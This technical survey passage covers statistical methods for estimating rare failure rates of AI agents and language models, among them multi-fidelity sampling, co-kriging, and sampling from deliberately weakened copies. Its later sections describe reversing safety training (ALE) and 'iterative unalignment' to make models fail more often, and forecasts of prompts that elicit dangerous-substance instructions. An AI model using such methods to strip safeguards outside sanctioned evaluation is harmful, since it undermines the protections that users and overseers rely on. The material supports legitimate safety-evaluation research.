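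They tested this on estimates of political bias, politeness and misinformation in text, using GPT-4o's labels and its stated confidence. Sampling directly by GPT-4o's uncertainty often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident. The robust version was essentially never worse than either active or uniform sampling, and was sometimes much better than both. It is guaranteed to be at least as good as both in large samples if the estimate of the judge's errors becomes accurate. An initial batch of a few hundred transcripts with no leaks would not make that estimate accurate. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning a smooth relationship between the uncertainty score and the probability of review.

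Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the judge's labels also cost money, the expert should read every transcript whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and sample the rest in proportion to the square root of the expected squared error. The plan above for the noisy judge has this form, since the expert reads all of the flagged transcripts and one in 21 of the others.

### Choosing scenarios with a cheap model

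When the cheap and expensive levels are different environments, the evaluator can choose which scenarios to run in the expensive one. This can help even where pairing saves little. In the earlier example of an agent that fails 10% of the time in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest, pairing single runs saved only 1% of the expensive runs. But an evaluator who knew which scenarios were risky could run only those and multiply the observed failure rate by 0.01. About 144 sandbox runs would give a relative standard error of 0.25, compared with 16,000 for scenarios drawn at random.

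Enough cheap runs can find the risky scenarios. Suppose each scenario has the same failure probability in cheap and expensive runs, and the evaluator flags every scenario that fails at least once in 20 cheap runs. This finds 88% of the risky scenarios, and Neyman allocation then reduces the variance 5.4-fold. With 50 cheap runs per scenario, the reduction is 36-fold. Either design takes about 1.3 million cheap runs, which would cost $130,000 as static probes at 10 cents each or $13 million as simulated runs at $10 each.

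Multi-fidelity importance sampling is a more general version of the same idea. Call the distribution of scenarios in real use d(x). The evaluator uses the cheap model to build a test distribution t(x) that contains more of the dangerous scenarios, draws scenarios from it, and runs them at the expensive level. The estimate is

average of F × d(X)/t(X) over the expensive runs.

A scenario drawn five times as often as it occurs in real use gets one-fifth of the weight in the average. The cheap results don't enter the average. A bad cheap model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as every scenario that could fail has some chance of being drawn.

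If each scenario always had the same outcome, the ideal test distribution would contain only the failing scenarios, in their natural proportions. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves that a single run would then give the exact failure rate. However, building this distribution requires already knowing the failure rate. If a language model answers the same scenario differently each time, the best choice is to draw each scenario in proportion to its natural probability, d(x), times the square root of its failure probability. Even then, the estimate always has some variance.

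*Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Cheng and Doostan, 2025) uses a soft cutoff to choose scenarios for the expensive test. Scenarios are more likely to be drawn as the cheap model's result gets worse, but none is ever ruled out. The paper explains that testing only the scenarios that fail at the cheap level would make the weighting invalid, because a scenario that fails only at the expensive level could never be drawn. One parameter sets how steep the cutoff is. A steeper cutoff finds more failures per run, but gives a larger weight to any failure that the cheap model didn't predict.

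Renganathan and Booth warn that a poorly chosen test distribution can give an estimate with higher variance than ordinary sampling, and that a method guided only by a model of past failures may miss an isolated group of failures. They mix some of the original distribution, d(x), into the test distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from d(x), no scenario can have a weight above ten, so a surprising failure can't dominate the estimate as it can in active inference.

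Improving the cheap model leads to a better test distribution but leaves less of the budget for expensive runs. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (Alsup and Peherstorfer, 2021) works out this trade-off for engineering models. The best cheap models were less accurate than engineers usually demand, because the expensive runs make up for their errors. In two numerical examples, combining the models reduced the error by more than a factor of ten compared with using the same budget for the expensive model alone.

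These engineering methods describe a scenario by a list of numbers, such as loads on a beam, for which d(x) is a known formula. Nobody has such a formula for the emails that staff will send to an agent. An evaluator can instead collect a large random pool of real requests, score them all with the cheap evaluation, and draw from the pool with known probabilities.

### Rare policy violations at Pinterest

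Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score. The probability of drawing an item is proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant, which gives even the safest-looking items a chance of being drawn. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate weights each one to correct for the uneven sampling.

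In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues showed the effect on precision in a simulation with 10,000 labels and 300,000 items, 0.5% of which broke the policy. Using the risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Getting an interval that narrow without the score would take more than three times as many labels.

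Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased and the intervals widened by 27% to 63%. An outdated safety model therefore makes the estimates less precise but doesn't create a false trend.

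The language model, which does the expert's job from the email example, makes labeling errors that weighting can't correct. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, a labeler with a false positive rate of 0.1% and 90% sensitivity will overstate that share by 90%. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to measure these errors, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when they become too large.

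### Simulated crashes in overtaking

The largest measured gain for a truly rare failure comes from testing automated vehicles. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) estimates how often a simulated vehicle hits a car that cuts in front of it. Each test lasts up to 20 seconds, and every driver chooses an action ten times a second, so fully describing one test takes more than 1,400 numbers. Reweighting all those choices would make the weights extremely uneven.

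Their approach changes the other drivers' behaviour only at critical moments, when simple models of the vehicle predict that a manoeuvre could cause a crash. At those moments, the simulation picks dangerous manoeuvres more often than human drivers do, and the weights correct for this. After the tests, the researchers group the results by the number of critical moments and, within each group, use control variates to remove some of the variation that the uneven sampling introduced. They calculate the control variates from the probabilities that each simple model assigned to the chosen manoeuvres. The averages of these control variates are known in advance, so the method needs no extra tests.

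Yang and colleagues counted the tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% of the crash rate. Ordinary simulated driving took 121 million tests, which implies roughly one crash per four million tests. Choosing dangerous manoeuvres reduced the number of tests to 6.76 million, and the control variates reduced it further to 592,000, about 200 times fewer than ordinary simulated driving.

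That run was lucky. Over 200 reshuffles of the results, the average requirement was 1.29 million tests, about 93 times fewer than with ordinary driving. Across vehicles with different driving parameters, the control variates made the evaluation about ten times faster on average, on top of the gain from choosing manoeuvres.

All these tests took place in simulation, and the vehicles followed short driving formulas much like those in the simple models used to choose the manoeuvres. A language model's failures are harder to predict from a simpler model, so a gain this large seems unlikely for the email agent.

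## Modelling failure across scenarios with co-kriging

Co-kriging uses the cheap results in the estimate itself, whereas importance sampling uses them only to choose which scenarios get an expensive test. The evaluator fits one statistical model to the cheap and expensive results, uses it to predict the expensive result for every scenario, including untested ones, and averages the predictions. This can take very few expensive runs, but the estimate depends on the statistical model's assumptions, especially when failures are rare.

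### Borrowing from similar scenarios

Suppose an expert gives each of the email agent's runs a danger score, where a score above zero means the agent leaked the file. A Gaussian process is a model that predicts this score for every scenario as a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation. It also gives each pair of scenarios a correlation, which is higher the more similar they are. Engineers often call the method kriging, after Danie Krige, who introduced it in geostatistics in 1951.

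Before any tests, let every scenario have a predicted score of μ with a standard deviation of σ. If a tested scenario then scores z, the prediction for another scenario, whose correlation with the tested one is ρ, becomes

mean: μ + ρ(z − μ), standard deviation: σ√(1 − ρ²).

When two scenarios have a correlation of 0.9, a single test in one reduces the standard deviation for the other by 56%. At a correlation of 0.1, the reduction is only 0.5%.

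### Adding the cheap results

In 2000 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a simple relation between two fidelity levels. If Z₁(x) is the cheap score for scenario x and Z₀(x) the expensive one, then

Z₀(x) = γZ₁(x) + δ(x),

where γ is a scale factor and δ is a difference with its own Gaussian process, independent of the cheap score. Le Gratiet (2018), in *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*, explains what this assumes. Once we know the cheap score for a scenario, the cheap scores of other scenarios can tell us nothing more about its expensive score.

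Le Gratiet also proves that fitting the levels one at a time gives the same predictions as fitting them together, provided that every scenario tested at the expensive level was also tested at the cheap one. The predicted expensive score is γ times the predicted cheap score, plus the predicted difference. Its variance is γ² times the variance of the cheap prediction, plus the variance of the difference, and more cheap runs can reduce only the first term.

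For example, suppose the email agent handles supplier requests (90% of use) and legal requests (10%). Many runs in the mock mailbox have shown that both kinds score −2 there. The evaluator sets γ to 1 and assumes that the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between supplier requests and 0 between supplier and legal requests. The evaluator can make two sandbox runs and uses both for supplier requests, which score −1.3 and −1.1.

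| | Supplier requests | Legal requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 90% | 10% |
| Score in the mock mailbox | −2 | −2 |
| Scores in the sandbox | −1.3, −1.1 | none |
| Predicted sandbox score | −1.24 | −2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.38 | 1 |
| Probability of a leak | 0.06% | 2.3% |
| Contribution to the failure rate | 0.0005 | 0.0023 |

In the two runs, the mock mailbox made supplier requests look 0.8 points safer than they are, on average. The model starts from a difference of zero, so it shrinks this estimate slightly and corrects its predictions for the other supplier requests by 0.76 points. Their estimated probability of a leak still falls from 2.3% to 0.06%, because the prediction is now much more certain. The prediction for the legal requests does not change.

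The failure rate is the average probability of a leak, with each scenario weighted by how often it occurs:

failure rate = Σ (share of use) × (probability that Z₀ is above zero).

The estimate here is 0.0028, and four fifths of it comes from legal requests, which nobody has tested in the sandbox. If the evaluator had assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 for the legal requests' difference, the estimate would be 0.0006, and with 1.5 it would be 0.0097. The estimate can therefore change about 18-fold depending on an assumption that no expensive run has checked.

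The 0.0028 is also an average over very different possibilities, which an evaluator would hide by reporting only the average. If all legal requests behave alike, there is a 98% chance that none of them leaks and a 2% chance that they all do.

### Yes-or-no results and text

Many evaluations record only whether the run failed. The model can then treat the score as latent (unobserved) and convert it to a failure probability with the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ. For example, a latent score of −3.09 gives a failure probability of Φ(−3.09), or about 0.001.

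Uncertainty about a latent score raises the estimated failure rate. If the prediction is −3.09 with a standard deviation of 1, the average failure probability is Φ(−3.09/√2), or 1.4%, which is 14 times the 0.1% it would be if the score were known to be −3.09. A clean run hardly changes this estimate, because it was likely anyway. A graded score is much more informative, since it shows how close the agent came to leaking.

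The bell-curve formulas also stop being exact with a latent score, so the evaluator has to approximate. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the arithmetic exact by treating failures and successes as the ordinary numbers 1 and 0 plus bell-shaped noise, although this is technically wrong. A standard latent-score model tested in the same paper had an error of 17 percentage points on one set of reasoning questions, compared with 6 for random sampling.

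The other difficulty is measuring similarity between scenarios, which a Gaussian process requires. For a beam or a car, the evaluator can compare loads or speeds. For text, an embedding model turns each request into a long list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator then calculates the correlation between two requests from the distance between their lists.

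### Choosing the next scenario and its level

The model gives an uncertainty for every scenario, so the evaluator can also use it to choose the next test. In the email example, the evaluator would learn little from another supplier run, and nothing more from running legal requests in the mock mailbox, where their score is already known. The next run should be a legal request in the sandbox.

Such active learning usually has to weigh one informative expensive run against many cheap ones. *mfEGRA* (Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox, 2019) does this in two steps. It first picks a scenario whose predicted score on the expensive evaluation is close to the failure threshold, relative to the prediction's uncertainty. It then calculates how much a run at each level, cheap or expensive, is expected to change the statistical model's predictions, giving more weight to scenarios near the threshold, and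 chooses the level that gives the most information per unit of cost.

They compared this method with one that chooses scenarios in a similar way but uses only the expensive level. On a two-input formula, where runs of the cheap versions counted as a hundredth and a thousandth of an expensive run, this method needed the equivalent of 26 expensive runs, while the expensive-only method needed 48, a saving of about 46%. On a model of an acoustic horn, where the cheap version was 40 times faster, it needed 19 instead of 25, a saving of 24%. In both cases the target was a median error below 0.1% of the failure rate.

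Simple counting would need about a million runs of the two-input formula for the same precision. Most of the gain therefore comes from the Gaussian process, and the lower-fidelity levels roughly halve an already small amount of computation. But the systems failed 30% and 38% of the time, so neither result is evidence about rare failures. Chaudhuri and colleagues also report a 48% saving on a four-input version of the horn that fails less often.

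Gong, Feng and Pan's (2022) study of automated vehicles, *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, is closer to the email problem. They simulated a car cutting in front of an automated vehicle and counted an accident if the gap fell below three metres. The true accident rate was about 0.0015. A detailed simulation updated the vehicle's speed every 0.2 seconds, and simulations that needed less computation updated it every 0.5 to 5 seconds.

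The method picks the scenario and simulation level that most reduce uncertainty about the accident rate per unit of cost. Using the expensive simulation alone, it needed 82 runs for about 70% of repeated experiments to estimate the rate within 10% of its true value. Adding a reasonably good cheap simulation reduced this to the equivalent of about 40 expensive runs. Simple counting would need about 70,000 runs by the usual formula.

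This is a very large saving for a failure almost as rare as the email agent's, but the problem was unusually easy. Two numbers, the initial gap and the relative speed, fully described each scenario. The simulation was deterministic, and it recorded the smallest gap in each run, so even a safe run showed how close the vehicle came to an accident. Language models are harder to evaluate this way because their answers vary from run to run and two numbers can't fully describe an email.

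### ProEval and transfer from earlier models

Huang and colleagues applied Gaussian processes to generative AI models. Their method uses other models' results on the same benchmark to learn which questions are hard and which ones models tend to fail together. It then tests the new model on a few questions and predicts its results on the rest.

The estimate comes from Bayesian quadrature, which treats the average result as an uncertain quantity and calculates its variance from the model's remaining uncertainty:

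variance of the average = (1/M²) × the sum of the covariances between all pairs of the M questions.

The method always picks the question that would reduce this variance the most. The variance depends on which questions the evaluator tests but not on the answers, so the evaluator can choose a whole batch in advance and run it in parallel.

The experiments covered 16 models and nine benchmarks. On the four benchmarks compared, the competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions to get within one percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Flash's true failure rate. The best version of the method often needed only one or two questions. But an estimate based on one question is almost entirely a prediction from other models, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when the estimate is within a point of it.

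These failures were also common. Random sampling put Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate at 17.3% on one reasoning benchmark and 7.0% on a mathematics one. An error of one percentage point is small compared with those rates, but it is ten times the email agent's failure rate. Even on the safety benchmarks, a failure meant that the model's label differed from people's labels, not that the model did something harmful.

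ProEval has only one fidelity level. For the email agent, it would predict the new agent's sandbox results from older agents' sandbox results, whereas co-kriging between test environments would predict them from the new agent's own results in the mock mailbox. ProEval's savings therefore don't show how well a mock mailbox would predict a sandbox. The horn and vehicle studies do combine fidelity levels, but neither tested a language model.

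### When similarity misleads

A Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. This is plausible when scenarios differ in the gap between cars, but "send the contract to Anna at Hartley" and "send the contract to Anna at Hartly" differ by one letter, and only one of the addresses may belong to the company. If the embedding places the two requests close together, a safe result for one will make the other look safe.

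ProEval's results suggest that text similarity is a weak guide. With a budget of 1% of the questions, the version that used other models' results on the same questions had a lower error than random sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash on all nine benchmarks. The version that used text embeddings directly beat random sampling on only two, and tuning the embeddings on earlier results raised this to four. Another version, which used embeddings but no earlier results, beat random sampling on six. With only 7 to 20 questions per benchmark, luck probably explains much of the difference between the embedding versions.

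The earlier models also have to resemble the new one. On the mathematics benchmark, choosing the wrong pair of earlier models raised the error by up to 100 times. Huang and colleagues therefore group models by their patterns of mistakes, and give no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an outlier, and even the best version of the method did worse than random sampling on four of seven benchmarks for that model. Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the new model's results come from the same Gaussian process as the earlier models' results. That assumption may not hold if a developer has just retrained the model to behave differently.

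### Scale factors and scenario weights

Kennedy and O'Hagan's original relation uses the same scale factor for every scenario. If supplier requests look more dangerous in the mock mailbox than they are, and legal requests look less dangerous, a single factor will be wrong for both, and the difference δ has to correct the errors. Le Gratiet lets the factor vary between scenarios and found this worthwhile for a fluid simulation, but estimating a varying factor requires expensive runs in each part of the scenario space.

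In the vehicle study, the coarsest simulation was poorly related to the detailed one. It updated the speed every five seconds, produced accidents in a whole region where the detailed simulation had none, and overstated the accident rate by 217%. Combining the two had still not reached the target precision after 60 units of compute, although the median estimate reached it sooner than with the detailed simulation alone. The method partly adjusted for the inaccuracy. It ran only four of these coarse simulations per detailed one, though each took a twenty-fifth of the compute, compared with about eight when a more accurate coarse version took a tenth.

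Testing cannot reveal errors in the scenario weights. In the email example, if legal requests make up 20% of use instead of 10%, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.0028 to 0.0050 with the same test results. Gong and colleagues took their weights from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. An evaluator can take the weights from a random sample of real requests, but the sample may miss rare kinds of request.

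### Failure regions that nobody has found

The most serious problem is a group of failing scenarios that the co-kriging model predicts to be safe. Active learning selects scenarios where the model predicts failure or its prediction is uncertain, so it may never test this group.

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, measured this on engineering test problems with four separate failure regions of known probability and overall failure rates between 0.002 and 0.005. Yeh counted a region as unlearned if its final estimated probability was less than half or more than twice the true value. This happened in 198 of 1,660 runs, and the estimated overall failure rate was too low in all of them.

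This result follows partly from the definition, because every unlearned region had an estimate that was too low, which tends to lower the total estimate. Overestimates in the other regions could have offset this, but they didn't. The finding was also exploratory, and all the tests used a single fidelity level.

In 181 of the 198 runs, the method used up its budget without meeting its stopping rule, which at least warns the evaluator. The other 17 runs stopped because the Gaussian process's estimated error was 2% or less, but their estimates were 11% to 62% too low. The stopping rule relies on the same Gaussian process as the estimate, so if the process assigns low uncertainty to a wrong prediction about a region, its error estimate will be wrong too.

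The results depend heavily on how the method searches for its next test. On three of these problems, a common search algorithm left a region unlearned in 59 of 60 runs when choosing one test at a time. Yeh recommends choosing from a large random pool of scenarios by default. This was usually safer, but 13 of the 17 falsely reassuring runs came from such pools.

Adding a cheap level helps reveal a hidden failure region only if that region also looks dangerous at the cheap level. Suppose 1% of the email agent's requests quote an old thread that contains an outsider's address, and the agent leaks the file in 10% of them. If the mock mailbox leaves out old threads, these requests will look like ordinary supplier requests, and the co-kriging estimate will omit their contribution of 0.001 to the failure rate.

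Yeh suggests checking how well the tests cover the scenarios, or validating the model on independent samples. A random set of expensive runs can also correct the model's bias on average, just as expert labels correct a judge. But even 500 random sandbox runs would probably contain no leak from an old thread.

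## Sampling from a more failure-prone copy of the model

The email agent seldom leaks in random sandbox runs, so its developer can instead test a stand-in that leaks more often, such as a copy with weakened safeguards that leaks in half of its runs. The developer can then use both models' probabilities for each transcript to estimate the original agent's leak rate. The tasks stay the same, unlike in importance sampling over scenarios, which gives the original agent riskier tasks.

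Work on language models started with Wu and Hilton (2024), who estimated how often a random prompt would make a chosen word the model's most probable next word. Most later methods fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's randomness leads to a failure.

### Weighting the copy's outputs

For one prompt, let o(y) be the probability that the original model writes output y, and v(y) the probability that the copy writes it. F(y) is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing outputs, and multiplying and dividing by v(y) gives

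p = Σ o(y)F(y) = Σ v(y) × [o(y)/v(y)] × F(y).

The second sum is an average over the copy's outputs, so the evaluator can estimate it by drawing n outputs from the copy, giving each failure the weight o(y)/v(y), adding up the weights and dividing by n. The estimate is unbiased if the copy can write every failing output that the original can.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the evaluator can calculate both o(y) and v(y) by passing the finished text through each model once.

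Suppose the original fails with probability 0.0001, and the copy fails half the time because it makes every failing output exactly 5,000 times as likely. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0002. Of 500 outputs from the copy, about 250 fail, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. Only the number of failures varies by chance, so if u is the copy's failure rate, the relative standard error is

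√[(1 − u)/(un)] = √(0.5/250) = 4.5%.

With 500 outputs from the original model, the relative standard error would be about 450%. Matching the copy's precision would take five million.

### Uneven weights

No real copy makes every failure more likely by the same factor. In their paper on iterative unalignment, Yang and colleagues split the squared relative standard error into two parts:

(1/n) × [(1 − u)/u + C²/u],

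where C is the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their mean. The first part shrinks as the copy fails more often. The second grows as the weights become more uneven, and a more heavily altered copy tends to have more uneven weights.

If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then 1 + C² = exp(s²), which is about 55 for s = 2. The 250 failures then have an effective sample size of about 4.6, meaning they are only as informative as 4.6 equally weighted failures, and the relative standard error rises from 4.5% to 47%. That is still as precise as sampling 46,000 outputs from the original model. But with s = 3 the relative standard error is about 570%, and the evaluator would have done better to sample the original.

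A few outputs dominate such estimates. With s = 2, half of the total weight comes from the heaviest 2.3% of failures, or about six out of 250. With s = 3, half comes from the heaviest 0.13%. A sample of 250 failures will contain none of these about 70% of the time, so most estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

The effective sample size can also be high when the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the original agent leaks in two equally common ways, by attaching the file and by pasting its text into the message, each with probability 0.00005. The copy attaches the file in half of its runs but pastes the text in only one run in 100,000. In 500 runs, the evaluator will almost certainly see only attachments. If their weights are all about equal, the estimate will be about 0.00005, half the true rate, with an apparent relative standard error of 4.5%. If one pasted leak appears, its weight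 of 5 will add 0.01 to the estimate, which is a hundred times the true rate. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't show whether the copy is missing a whole kind of failure.

### Why long transcripts make it worse

The weight of an output is the product of one ratio per token:

o(y)/v(y) = Π [original's probability of the token] / [copy's probability of the token].

The logarithm of the weight is therefore a sum over tokens. If each token adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation s of 0.1 × √T for an output of T tokens. A 400-token reply has s = 2, which divides the effective sample by 55. A 900-token reply has s = 3. A 10,000-token agent transcript has s = 10, which divides the effective sample by more than 10⁴³.

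Only the tokens that the model generates affect the weight. Angell and colleagues show that in a conversation, the user's text has the same probability whichever model is replying, so it cancels out of the ratio. A tool's output cancels for the same reason. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the weight must include every token of that reasoning, even if the judge reads only the answer. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason this way.

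Three settings keep the weights under control. The first is how far the copy departs from the original. The second mixes some of the original's next-token probabilities into the copy's, so that no single token can have a very large ratio. The third makes the copy write only the opening of the reply and lets the original finish it, so every token after the handover has a ratio of exactly 1. In the example above, a handover after 100 tokens would keep s at 1 however long the reply was. An early handover suits chatbots, which often comply or refuse in their first sentence, but it would help less with an agent that reads 30 emails before doing anything wrong.

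As with scenarios, the ideal is to draw only failures, in their natural proportions. Angell and colleagues run a pilot on a tenth of the requests and pick the settings that come closest to this ideal.

### How well it worked on harmful requests

For each of the 313 harmful requests and five models described earlier, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs from the copy and compared the estimate with a direct count from 10,000 outputs of the original. The estimates generally matched the counts. The reported 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples is the ratio of 10,000 to sample sizes of 1,000 and 500, so the actual reduction could be larger for the rarest failures.

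The comparison can't show this, because it leaves out every request for which the direct count found no failure. For Olmo-3-7B, only about 56 of the 313 requests remain. A directly counted rate of 0.0001 also rests on a single failure, with a 95% interval from about 0.000003 to 0.0006. The evidence is therefore much better for rates of one in a thousand than for one in ten thousand.

Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to leading but harmless questions, using 20 questions for each behaviour. Sampling from the copy was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

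### Extrapolating from where failures are common

Logit Path Extrapolation blends the next-token scores (logits) of the original model and a less safe version in different proportions, and measures the failure rate of several blends that fail often enough for the failures to be counted. The logarithm of the failure rate tends to fall in a roughly straight line as the original's share increases, so the evaluator extends the line to estimate the original model's failure rate, without weighting the samples.

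*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* describes a related method that needs labels for only one blend. It compares a model before and after safety training, and reverses the change that the training made:

log-probability of a token = before + α × (before − after) − a constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the model after training, 0 gives the model before it, and larger values give models that fail more and more often. To choose α, ALE measures how far the outputs drift from those of the model before training, which requires no labels.

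The evaluator then labels one batch of outputs, and the share that fail gives the failure rate at that α. The same failures also give the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the failing outputs' probabilities, so the slope of its logarithm is the average rate at which the failures' log-probabilities change with α. The evaluator can calculate this average using only the two models' token probabilities.

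In ALE's main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without its running time revealing anything about them. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed. The model after training is 5.5 steps away. If the log failure rate fell by 1.5 per step, that model's failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−8.25), or about 0.00003. Because the distance is so large, a slope just 10% smaller would make the estimate 2.3 times as high.

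The tests covered 41 failure rates for versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts for 37 of them, including some rates of a few in 100,000. In a separate comparison on 32 failure rates for single-line code, ALE was typically off by a factor of 1.35, while a line fitted to four blends with the same total number of labels was typically off by a factor of 2.11.

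### When reweighting misses the failures

The ALE experiments also tested importance sampling on the same outputs, so they give the clearest evidence on when it goes wrong. Importance sampling worked well on single-line answers, where a failure takes only one form. The most accurate version, which used a labeled pilot to choose the blend, was typically off by a factor of 1.19, but it needed about four times as many labels as ALE.

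The results were less consistent for whole functions, which can fail in several ways. For each of 12 failure rates, the ALE paper reports what share of the failures in the direct count also appeared among the altered model's failures. Whenever that share was above 90%, one of the importance-sampling estimates was the closest. In one case with a share of zero, both importance-sampling estimates were at least 60 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. The 95% interval for one of the two low estimates ran from only 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, so it did not reveal the error. In another case with a share of zero, a single heavily weighted output made one importance-sampling estimate 11 times too high.

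Making the altered model fail more often can cause importance sampling to greatly underestimate a failure rate. When the researchers moved α three steps beyond ALE's choice, the typical error across 35 failure rates was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At two steps beyond, a single piece of code had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that same failure rate. At three steps, the altered model didn't write that code once in 1,024 tries.

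Extrapolation can also fail, because the trend may not stay linear beyond the measured range. ALE's estimate was five times too high in one case and eight times too low in another. An evaluator can calculate both the extrapolation and importance-sampling estimates from the same labels, and a large gap between them is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because in the case where ALE's estimate was eight times too low, both importance-sampling estimates were also far too low.

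### Retraining the copy, or doing without one

Building a failure-prone copy usually requires some examples of the failure, which may be hard to find if it happens once in ten million runs. Iterative unalignment retrains the model towards the failure without any examples. It needs a signal that rises smoothly as the model gets closer to failing, such as the probability of a particular command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the method increases this penalty whenever the importance weights become too uneven.

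Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using 319 events, most of them the appearance of a chosen word in a text of up to 50 tokens. They could calculate the true probabilities of these events very precisely, down to one in a billion. For 60 GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, estimates from 128 outputs were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability 95% of the time. For events between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method, including training, took less than an 800th of the computing time of direct sampling.

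At the email agent's failure rate, training the copy might take more computing time than it saves. One of the events, in which three words appear in a set order, had a probability of about 0.0001. To estimate this probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, direct sampling needed 29,000 outputs, while sampling from the retrained copy needed 256. But with training included, using the copy took more than twice as much computing time as direct sampling.

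Weighted ensemble sampling uses only the original model. The model generates many outputs in parallel, and the method pauses them at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups. It duplicates texts in small groups that seem likely to end in a failure, drops some from large groups, and adjusts the texts' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Liu and colleagues, who adapted the method from molecular simulation, prove that the estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped.

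The gains so far are small. For toxic endings to a children's story (a rate of about 0.000012), the best way of grouping used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later, and it roughly halved the number of samples needed. Using the toxicity score throughout was worse than direct sampling. For three kinds of harmful request, Liu and colleagues also report smaller errors than an importance-sampling method modelled on Angell and colleagues' method, but the failure rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%. For the two more common kinds, the error was about 15%, and direct sampling with the same budget would typically have done slightly better.

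The main advantage of sampling from a more failure-prone copy is that evaluators can reuse the samples if they change the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the failure rate from 0.00004 to 0.0003, estimates from the old samples were off by 1% to 14%. Estimates from two methods built around the original definition were about 60% too low.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | When it goes wrong |
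|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling from an altered copy | Access to the model's internals and some examples of failure | The copy rarely writes a common kind of failure |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Next-token probabilities from the model and a less safe version, and labels for several blends | The log failure rate doesn't follow a straight line |
| ALE | Next-token probabilities from before and after safety training, and labels for one blend | The line bends between that blend and the target model |
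| Iterative unalignment | The ability to retrain the model and a smooth signal of approaching failure | The signal ignores some kinds of failure |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Control over unfinished outputs and a way to sort them | Unfinished outputs give little hint of how they will end |

An outside evaluator without access to the model's internals can use only the score-guided version of weighted ensemble sampling, which did worse than direct sampling on the stories.

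### From a small test set to deployment

All of these methods estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time. A deployed model receives millions of different prompts, and the riskiest of them may be far more likely to cause a failure than any prompt in a test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, to predict how much riskier those prompts will be.

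Jones and colleagues estimate the failure probability of each test prompt and look at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. Let pₘ be the failure probability that only one prompt in m exceeds. For many distributions, ln(−ln pₘ) decreases linearly with ln m once m is large. They fit this line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger m.

For example, suppose in a set of 1,000 prompts, −ln(pₘ) is 20 for m = 100 and 10 for m = 1,000. The riskiest prompt in 1,000 then has a failure probability of about 0.005%. If −ln(pₘ) keeps halving with each tenfold increase in m, the failure probability will be 0.7% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 8% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of the 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failures.

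Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts that asked several Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

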